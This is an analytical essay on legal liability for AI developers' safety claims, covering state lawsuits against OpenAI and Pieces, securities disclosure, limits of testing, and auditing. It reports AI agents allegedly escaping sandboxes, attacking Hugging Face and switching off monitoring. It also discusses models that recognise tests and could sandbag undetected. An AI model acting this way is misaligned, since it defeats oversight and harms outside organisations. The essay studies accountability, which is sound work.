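Under the settlement, according to a Mondaq article by lawyers, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, it must either disclose what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about the products' known limitations, including risks to patients, and about misuses that could make errors more likely. The terms last for five years, though Pieces can ask the state to cancel them after one.

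Texas imposed no financial penalty, although its law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Pieces admitted nothing. It maintained its error rate was accurate and said the state's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, not whether its products were safe, and that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations by risk.

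Pieces has a reasonable objection to the press release. Texas announced that the company had made deceptive claims, but the settlement didn't decide whether it had, and the announcement gave no error rate of its own. A regulator's announcement is itself a public claim, and a hospital shouldn't treat an allegation in it as a finding. Safety was still relevant to the agreement, which required warnings about risks to patients. And if the industry has no standard meaning for "severe hallucination", a company that advertises a rate for it has more reason to explain the term.

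The remedy would have helped the pharmacies. Its first option would have revealed the rule for replacing poor recordings, and its second would have let an auditor listen to the discarded calls. Neither option requires a regulator to know the right answer, so the remedy is practical for claims that the state lacks the expertise to test.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is challenging OpenAI's claims about its internal model testing, which customers have almost no way to observe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its internal tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI had also described its monitoring as robust and its sandboxes (isolated test environments) as strong enough to stop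 models from breaking out and doing damage.

The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

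Much will depend on exactly what OpenAI said and when. "Robust" may be close to puffery. "Constant oversight" is more specific, but it could mean that people were watching, that software was watching, or only that somebody would check the logs later. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI did the same, it could argue that automated monitoring counts as oversight. The state could reply that a reasonable reader would expect constant oversight to detect hundreds of agents attacking another company.

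#### The 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's wording could give that impression.

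The total doesn't show how many of the cases harmed anyone outside the company. The complaint describes several that allegedly did, including unauthorised access to a foreign government's health data. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI could correct any false impression by publishing the date, cause and effect of each incident, without details that would help an attacker.

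#### The two legal claims

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in ordinary fraud, because a statement can qualify if it is likely to deceive the public. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that any particular customer lost money.

A business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its own computers would care a great deal whether the company can control them. But OpenAI could reasonably object that how it isolates experimental models doesn't affect someone's decision to use ChatGPT to draft emails.

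The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Even if OpenAI had never published anything about its sandboxes, Bonta could still argue that the danger to outsiders outweighed the value of unsafe testing. A court might therefore order better containment without deciding that OpenAI deceived anybody, or find deception but no nuisance.

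#### What California wants

Bonta is seeking a court order requiring monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up the resulting profits, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would apply separately to the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

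The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. A single violation by both defendants would cost them $5,000 in total. If the court counted a violation for each of a million customers who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts sometimes count a large number of violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

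The demand that OpenAI give up profits may matter more than the penalty, because a small penalty can't deter a firm that keeps what it earned from a false claim. But it would be hard to work out how much OpenAI earned because people believed its sandboxes were secure.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out over an industry-wide problem. It also told the Associated Press that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and that it promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention.

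These steps are relevant to whether a court needs to order further changes, but the charge of deception concerns what OpenAI said before the attack. If every developer has trouble containing its agents, OpenAI's difficulties may be more understandable, but the company also had a reason to promise less. The same standard should apply to competitors such as Anthropic, whose past assurances about containment deserve examination because it has also had incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. When Bonta filed the suit, no court had ruled on either of his claims.

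### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped people who carried out mass shootings, and became addictive to children. It also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT was safe, could carry out complex tasks, and had gone through adequate safety testing.

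Some statements that Florida cites are much easier to test than others. OpenAI says that safety is "core to our mission", which is hard to disprove because a company can care about safety and still do badly at it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which many adults would take as a salesman's exaggeration. A claim that a product passed adequate safety tests is more specific, so a court could ask which tests OpenAI ran, how long they took, and whether staff objected.

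Florida's evidence about the testing includes former employees' criticism that OpenAI rushed its safety review of GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. It also includes an open letter from several former employees, who warned that AI firms have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The letter suggests a motive for cutting corners but doesn't show that OpenAI did so with any particular model. Records of the GPT-4o review would be much better evidence.

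The complaint also quotes Altman as saying in April 2025 that developers learn to make AI safe by deploying it "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida treats this as evidence that OpenAI purposely gave up safety to keep ChatGPT on the market. OpenAI could reply that its chief executive openly explained how the company worked. That would be a fair answer to someone who heard the talk, but not much of an answer to a parent who had seen only an advertisement describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers. Florida also objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't warn that ChatGPT can be wrong. Courts and regulators generally don't let a company correct a misleading headline with a warning that customers are unlikely to see.

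#### Why Florida named Altman

Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. It alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and personally chose which features went into the product. To win, the state would normally need evidence of what he did or knew, because running a company doesn't make an executive liable for everything that happens in it.

Naming him keeps OpenAI's shareholders from bearing the whole cost if the evidence exists, but otherwise it mainly attracts publicity. The complaint quotes a board member's harsh description of his character, but a court can't infer from his character that a specific safety claim was false.

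Florida's suit has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Fraudulent misrepresentation is harder to prove than a deceptive practice because the state must show that the defendant knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. The state could therefore lose on fraud and still win on deception. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

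#### Eight more suits and a federal inquiry

On 14 October 2026, eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Their common allegation, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

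If states sue separately, their courts could disagree about whether the same sentence is deceptive, because each state has its own law and judges. That would be expensive for OpenAI and confusing for other developers. But a lenient ruling in one state wouldn't end the other states' suits, and each state may obtain documents that the others can use.

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI says it had not yet released the most capable model involved. The difference matters because a containment failure during testing calls for different remedies than a decision to sell an unsafe product.

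Reuters reported in September 2026 that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC has warned that false or unsupported claims about how well an AI product works may break federal law. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but if it obtains an order against the company, breaching that order can be costly. In an industry-wide inquiry, the FTC can also compare what several developers promised with what each did, which is harder in a suit against one company.

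### When a developer sells shares

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, which describes its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the registered shares can sue if the document contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

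The company is liable for a material mistake even if it was an honest one, so the investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. The usual measure of damages is the fall in the shares' value, and the company can reduce what it owes by showing that something else caused the fall.

The company, its chief executive, its chief financial officer, its chief accounting officer and at least a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement. The signers, the other directors and the banks that underwrite the sale can all be liable, but everyone except the company has a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe that the document was true. A director who approves a claim about model safety therefore has to be able to show what she asked. She can't safely rely on everyone else seeming satisfied, as the people who signed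 the Nimrod's safety case did.

The law that protects companies' forecasts when the forecasts come with suitable warnings also doesn't apply to a company's first public offering. Courts still consider the warnings, but a developer going public has less protection for its forecasts than GitLab had.

#### Opinions and warnings

Adding "we believe" to a claim in a registration statement gives a company only limited protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

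By the same reasoning, a developer might mislead investors by writing "we believe the risk of catastrophic harm is low" if its evaluators had objected to that conclusion, or if nobody had tested the relevant ability. *Omnicare* requires the basis of an opinion to be roughly what a reasonable investor would expect, though a company needn't mention every dissenting employee. This test suits safety judgements because a court can examine how the developer reached its judgement without deciding whether the risk really was low.

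A warning that something could happen can also mislead if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over risk warnings in its regular financial reports. The investors alleged that Alphabet had warned that privacy and security problems could occur without revealing that it had already discovered one. An AI developer would run the same risk if it told investors that its models "may" escape from a test environment when it knew that they had.

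Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk. A system card reports what a particular model did, such as working around safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The risk section of a filing warns investors about what could reduce the value of their shares, so it tends to describe things that might happen. As a result, a filing can present an incident as a possibility even though a system card has already reported how often it occurred.

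A developer can have good reasons for writing the card and the filing differently. Investors don't need the settings of every test, and many risks are hypothetical. But the documents shouldn't contradict each other. Anthropic's September card describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and reports that Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment. A reader comparing the card with the filing should check whether both present events that have already happened as facts, and whether both express the same degree of confidence. The length of the risk section is a poor guide, because a company can protect itself by warning about everything without showing which danger worries it most.

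#### Who securities law protects

Section 11 protects only investors, who must generally be able to trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. A hospital that relied on a false sentence in that statement can't use section 11 unless it also bought the shares. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Grants Motion To Dismiss Securities Class Action* reports that in February 2026 a federal court in California dismissed claims against the shoe company Allbirds, partly because the investors lacked standing to sue over its registration statement.

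Investors may also care too little about the worst risks. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders' expected loss is $50 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which few of them would notice. The expected damage to everyone else is $1 billion. A false statement about that risk could therefore matter enormously to the public but barely affect the share price. Securities law works better for claims that affect sales, such as whether a model is secure enough for banks to use.

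### Candour or boilerplate

Lawsuits can make developers more careful about what they publish, but can also lead them to say less. GitLab's vaguest statements were among its safest legally, and in the case Cooley describes, technical terms were riskier than plain ones. OpenAI's own disclosures have been used against it. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, as well as its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI.

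A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from this that the safest system card is a short one. Suppose a precise claim would earn a firm $5 million more in sales than a vague one, but the firm would lose $100 million if the claim proved wrong, even through an honest mistake. If the claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $2 million and the firm should publish it. At 10%, the expected loss is $10 million, and a firm that cared only about money would publish the vague version.

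There are two ways to change that decision without excusing false claims. One is to make vagueness less profitable. If hospitals refused to buy without a precise error rate, and publishing one was therefore worth $20 million in sales, the firm would publish it even with a 10% chance of being wrong. Regulators can have a similar effect by requiring companies to disclose the information, as SB 53 does for catastrophic risk and the Pieces settlement does for advertised measurements. General deception law can't do this alone because it mostly governs what a company chooses to say.

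The other way is to treat honest mistakes more gently than concealment. American courts already have a rule for this purpose. If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because otherwise shops might leave steps broken. Courts often refuse to extend the rule to a company's report on what went wrong, and covering every such report would go too far, since the report may be the only evidence that an earlier assurance was false. But a court or regulator setting a penalty can consider how the mistake came to light.

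Liability is most useful when it targets the difference between what a company knew and what it told people. If OpenAI had evidence that agents were escaping while it continued to assure the public of constant oversight, a heavy penalty would encourage other developers to correct their assurances sooner. If it honestly believed its monitoring worked, an order to improve the monitoring and describe it accurately would do more good than a large fine. Any penalty should be lower if the developer reported the failure before anyone asked, and should increase with each month that it knew about the failure but left the old assurance on its website.

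## How can a firm answer for a system it cannot explain?

A heavy penalty for hiding information works only if someone at the firm had that information. AI developers can often say truthfully that nobody did, because nobody can fully explain why a large model gives one answer rather than another.

Suppose the maker of the pharmacy telephone assistant publishes a new claim: "In 3,000 staged calls about missed doses, the assistant never agreed that a caller should take a double dose to catch up. We are 95% confident that it will do so in fewer than one such call in 1,000." Some months later, a man about to fly to Singapore asks whether he should take two tablets tomorrow, and the assistant says "yes". The maker's engineers find that it makes this mistake much more often when a caller mentions a long flight, but they have no idea why.

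### Withheld, scattered or unreadable

An outsider who asks why an AI system behaved as it did may get no answer for any of three reasons. The company may be withholding information, such as its test scripts. Its employees may each know part of the answer without anyone having put the parts together. Or the answer may lie inside the model, in a form nobody can yet interpret.

Secrecy can be legitimate. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law article about computers that make important decisions, gives the example of tax audits. If the authorities published the rule that selects returns for audit, cheats would write their returns to avoid it. Similarly, the maker could say that if it published its test scripts, rivals would train their assistants to pass the test. That is a reason to keep the scripts off its website, but not for withholding them from a regulator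 who must keep them confidential.

Now suppose a support worker had already logged two complaints from travellers, but the person who wrote the scripts didn't know the log existed. The maker can still say it made an honest mistake, but not that it had no way of knowing, because it could have asked the support desk. Some organisations also avoid asking. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear industry, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, formally complied with the rules while habitually engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

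Training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and no engineer writes the rule it follows. Kroll and colleagues point out that the source code of such a system shows how it learned but not the rule it arrived at, which sometimes no human can explain. This is the only ignorance that the maker couldn't have cured by disclosing something or asking a colleague. It excuses the maker from saying why long flights matter, but not from responsibility for a claim that went further than the tests could support, because the maker knew all along that it couldn't read the model.

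A firm can say "We don't know why it did that" in all three situations, so an investigator should first find out who might know and whether anyone has asked them.

### How much a clean test shows

A developer that can't explain how its model works has to judge the model by its behaviour. If the model makes a particular mistake with probability p on each call, the probability that it gets through n independent calls without making it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 calls and a p of 0.1%, that is about 5%. So if the true rate were above 0.1%, a test of 3,000 calls would have at least a 95% chance of catching the mistake. If a test of n calls finds no mistakes, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, because e⁻³ is close to 5%.

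| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow, with 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The maker's arithmetic was therefore right, but its claim is weaker than it sounds. If the pharmacies take 10 million calls about missed doses, as many as 10,000 callers could hear that doubling up is fine. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. Only the last row would support an error rate as low as the one Pieces advertised. If engineers change the model during testing, they have to start counting again, because they are now testing a different model.

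The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If 100 people each read the same 30 scripts, the trial has 3,000 calls, but a model that handles a script correctly once will probably do so again. At worst, those calls count as only 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%.

The formula's most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. If none of the staged callers mentioned a flight, the trial provides almost no evidence about travellers, however many calls it included. The maker can fill that gap once somebody thinks of it, but a model that can distinguish tests from real use creates a gap that is much harder to fill.

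### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score is the share of pairs, made up of one test and one real conversation, in which it ranked the test as more likely to be a test. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors.

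The models were asked directly whether they were being tested. A model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted, and Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the models acted on what they recognised. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from what any one developer's customers type.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal representation of being under test changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, saying so has little effect on what they do.

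Both findings could be right, because what a model writes about tests doesn't reliably reflect its internal signals. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internals are open to researchers. All six had an internal signal that separated tests from ordinary conversation better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no hint that the model had recognized a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers did hint at it. A developer that finds no mention of a test in its model's written reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model treated the test as ordinary conversation.

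Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, describes what is probably the same case. It identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticizes the card for treating the episode as a footnote. If Apollo's tests could no longer distinguish a safe model from one that behaved well only when tested, Apollo was right to decline, because a clean score would have told readers less than its refusal did.

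The effect on the testing limit can be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 600 of the 3,000 tests are then evidence about real use, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 50,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A developer usually can't tell which error is happening, or how often.

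### What the maker can still answer for

#### Its procedure

The maker can explain what its staff did even though it can't explain the mistake about flights. Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" to describe decisions made under announced rules that are applied consistently in each case. They had in mind decisions such as the American visa lottery, but a safety trial can meet the same standard. Before the first call, the maker would decide on the scripts, the number of calls, what counts as a mistake, and which result would stop the launch.

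It could prove that it had done so without publishing the scripts. Kroll and colleagues propose one tool for this, the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The maker publishes a short code calculated from the document containing its rules. It can later show the document to an inspector, who recalculates the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a blog post about the same research, explains that such links between what an organisation discloses and what it keeps secret often allow oversight with only partial transparency.

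Fixing the rules in advance guards against luck as well as dishonesty. An assistant that makes the mistake once in 1,000 calls has a 5% chance of a clean trial, so a maker that ran the trial 14 times would have a better than even chance of at least one clean result to publish. The maker would have to register every trial publicly. Otherwise, it could fix the rules for 14 trials in advance and publish only the best result.

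Kroll and colleagues stress that consistent rules are not necessarily good ones. The engineer who replaced the poor recordings in the maker's earlier trial was following a rule. Even a trial that followed its rules perfectly would have missed the mistake about flights if nobody in the scripts was travelling.

#### Its reasoning

The maker can also defend how it got from its evidence to its claim without looking inside the model. A statistician could ask why the maker treated 100 readings of one script as separate tests, or why it thought the scripts covered what callers say.

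Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out an argument that outsiders can examine. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), an outside assessment, restates its claims, including that Anthropic's tests found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests. If the claim about hiding is wrong, the clean result loses most of its value. A critic could challenge that claim by asking how realistic the tests were and how often the model recognised them as tests.

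#### Its stated uncertainty

One false claim doesn't show that the maker was wrong to be 95% confident in it, but many false claims might. If the maker publishes 40 claims at that level of confidence, about two should turn out to be false. If ten do, the maker is overconfident, regardless of how its models work.

Some doubts are hard to quantify. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance by Opus 4.6 and found no explicit cases. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes its warning that sufficiently subtle cases "could easily go undetected by an assessment like this". If someone later finds such a case, Anthropic can fairly say that it warned readers, but it can't fairly keep citing the assessment as strong evidence that there were none.

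#### Monitoring and correction

Reviewing recordings of real calls shows how an assistant performs in actual use. Suppose the assistant takes 10,000 calls a day about missed doses and wrongly agrees to a double dose in one of every 2,000, or five times a day. If pharmacists review a random 1% of the recordings, they will hear a mistake about once every 20 days, by which time roughly 100 callers will have had bad advice. If they review 20%, they will hear about one a day. The maker can promise in advance to review a set share of calls and be held to that promise.

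Monitoring works best for mistakes that happen often and that people survive. With a risk such as a model helping somebody start an epidemic, the first failure that monitors notice may be the epidemic itself.

The maker doesn't need an explanation to respond either. As soon as it learns of the mistake, it can send every call about missed doses to a pharmacist, warn the pharmacies and correct its claim. Repairing the model is harder. If engineers retrain it until it answers travellers correctly, they can't be sure whether they have removed the fault or only the trigger they knew about, and a nurse on night shifts may still get a wrong "yes". The maker therefore needs to run a new trial before it restores the claim. A developer that has let the public download its model can't recall the copies, so it has fewer ways to correct a mistake and should be more careful about what it claims before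 release.

#### The outcome

A law can also hold the maker strictly liable, which means it must pay for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. American courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives. The traveller wouldn't have to show what the maker should have done differently, which would be difficult when nobody understands the model. He would still have to prove that the assistant's answer made him ill. Kierans and colleagues consider this kind of proof a serious obstacle in medicine, where it can be hard to tell a doctor's error from a software fault.

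Strict liability can apply even when the published claim is true. One mistake in 2,000 calls is within the maker's stated limit of one in 1,000, but the traveller is still ill. The rule also means a firm gains nothing in court by not understanding its own product.

Strict liability doesn't force the firm to stop, however. In 10 million calls, the assistant would make 5,000 mistakes. If one in 100 of those injured somebody, at an average cost of $50,000, the firm would owe $2.5 million. Paying pharmacists a dollar a call to handle the calls instead would cost $10 million. A firm that cared only about money would compensate the injured and leave the assistant running, so callers would still need an accurate safety claim to decide whether to trust it. And if the harm could exceed everything the firm owns, the firm might be unable to pay for all of it, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

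### What AI safety cases leave out

Aircraft designers can't foresee every failure either, but they don't rely on tests alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in older industries. It finds that AI researchers have borrowed the structured argument, its notation and its track record from those industries, but have mostly neglected the work that a safety case is supposed to reflect.

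In those industries, engineers start a safety case when design begins and maintain the case until the system is retired. They list the hazards, remove the ones they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. Then a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

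AI safety cases have tended to focus on the decision to release a model. Feakins and colleagues argue that this amounts to calling a model safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft, by comparison, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one check among many.

They also found faults in the arguments themselves. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but omits the reasoning that should connect the two. Some AI researchers define catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which can leave smaller harms out of the analysis.

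The main criticism is fair, although Clymer and colleagues said that they were writing about deployment and that their approach could be adapted to decisions about training. But the comparison with aircraft also shows how much less AI developers can predict. An engineer can calculate the load that a wing will bear, so a careful design is itself evidence of safety. An AI developer can remove material about weapons from its training data and document the removal, but it can't calculate what the finished model will do. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may work poorly for such systems.

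Their advice to remove hazards early is still useful, because a firm can often remove a hazard without understanding it. If the maker had listed "agrees to a double dose" as a hazard at the start, it could have kept the assistant from handling questions about missed doses and given callers a separate button to reach the pharmacist. Nobody would have needed to know how the model responds to long flights to protect the callers who pressed it.

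### A duty to keep records

Kierans and colleagues want frontier developers to document their safety measures and any unexpected abilities throughout development. They argue that American courts could already treat a failure to take such precautions as negligence. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care, even though going without a receiver was common practice, because one cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

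By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse a missing precaution by pointing out that its competitors omit it too. A court could look instead at voluntary standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that many AI companies already appear to be in breach. That conclusion is a little too strong, since a voluntary standard is only evidence of what is reasonable, and somebody would have to sue over an actual harm.

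They also borrow from nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security can be liable for harm that a third party causes. AI companies would likewise remain responsible when someone misuses their models. In return, a developer that earned a federal safety certificate would have its liability capped. The cap follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry pays after an accident.

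The cap is the weakest part of the proposal. It might persuade firms to seek certification, but it would reduce a firm's possible loss in the disasters where that loss is already too small compared with the harm. Kierans and colleagues concede that the nuclear cap doesn't limit the risk, and that lawsuits, which come after the harm, need regulation alongside them. They are more persuasive on opacity. Even if nobody can fully interpret a model, the developer can record how it built the model, what abilities it discovered, and why it made each safety decision.

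### Does this only reward paperwork?

If a firm can satisfy its critics by following a procedure, it may hire people to write procedures. The Nimrod had a safety case and still crashed. A large developer can pay for more documentation than a small one, and after an accident a firm can use its documentation to argue that it did everything on the list. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". According to Feakins and colleagues, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds, arguing that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

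But a procedure deserves credit only for problems it could have caught. If the maker would have launched the assistant however it performed on the staged calls, the pharmacies learn nothing from the maker's perfect record of following the rules. They can ask what result would have stopped the launch, and whether the procedure has ever stopped or changed a launch. The Nimrod's unfinished safety case would have failed that check.

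Even a bad file can help investigators later, as the Nimrod's helped Haddon-Cave. To keep firms from using the file to escape liability, a court could reduce a penalty for good procedure but still require the firm to compensate victims. The maker would still compensate the traveller, and the court would use the maker's records to decide whether to fine it for carelessness as well.

### When to say "we do not know"

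If a developer's tests would probably have come out the same whether its claim was true or false, it should say that it doesn't know whether the claim is true. Scripts that include no travellers have this problem when the claim is about travellers. A test of honesty may have it too if the model recognises that it is being tested, and so may a test of ability that every new model passes easily.

Anthropic seems to have been near this point with Opus 4.6. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the company said it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer straightforwardly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for autonomy. Its decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions. The critique credits Anthropic for its openness but objects that it proposed nothing for when formal tests stop giving clear results. The objection is reasonable.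 People who work with a model every day notice things that no test measures, but these 16 worked for the company that wanted to release it.

An admission of ignorance is useful only if it is specific. "AI can be unpredictable" is true of every model. The maker could instead write: "We do not know how the assistant responds to callers who are changing time zones, because none of our test calls covered this. Until we have tested it, those callers will speak to a pharmacist." It shouldn't write "we do not know" about something it is keeping secret or could have learned from its own support desk.

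### The decision to release

Kroll and colleagues observe that choosing a system nobody can interpret, when an interpretable one is available, is a design decision. The people who made it can give their reasons, even if they can't explain anything the system does afterwards.

One defence of such decisions comes from medicine. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, and waiting for a full explanation would have been cruel. But an anaesthetic doesn't act differently because it is in a trial, and an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout the operation. So the comparison supports releasing an unexplained model where the benefits are large, the tests are informative, and somebody can step in when it goes wrong. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to check can easily meet these conditions, but one that might help someone build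 a weapon could fail the last two even if its benefits were large.

The maker of the pharmacy assistant used a large language model for a question that a recording could have handled by saying "Please hold for the pharmacist." The maker may have had a good reason, such as evidence that callers hang up on recordings and then guess the answer. If so, it should be able to produce that evidence when the traveller's lawyer asks.

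## Can outside auditors do the checking that the public cannot?

A lawyer for the injured traveller can force the pharmacy assistant's maker to hand over its evidence, but a pharmacy usually can't see that evidence before it buys the assistant. The maker may have good reasons to keep its test scripts secret, and recordings of real calls contain patients' medical details. But the maker could show both to an auditor who promised confidentiality, and the auditor could tell pharmacies whether the published error rate was right.

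Frontier developers have stronger reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help someone build one, and describing a safeguard in full makes it easier to break. Even if developers published everything, most readers couldn't interpret it. Six years after *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended a task force on auditing, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out what an audit should involve. It defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety claims and practices by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they could gain from its recommendations.

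They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the firm. The public version of a model may be well protected while staff use another version with wider permissions. Engineers may loosen a filter after the auditor leaves. Thieves who stole the model's weights could run it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

### Four levels of assurance

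Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much she took on trust. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment in new auditing methods.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What she takes on trust | Deception she can rule out | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
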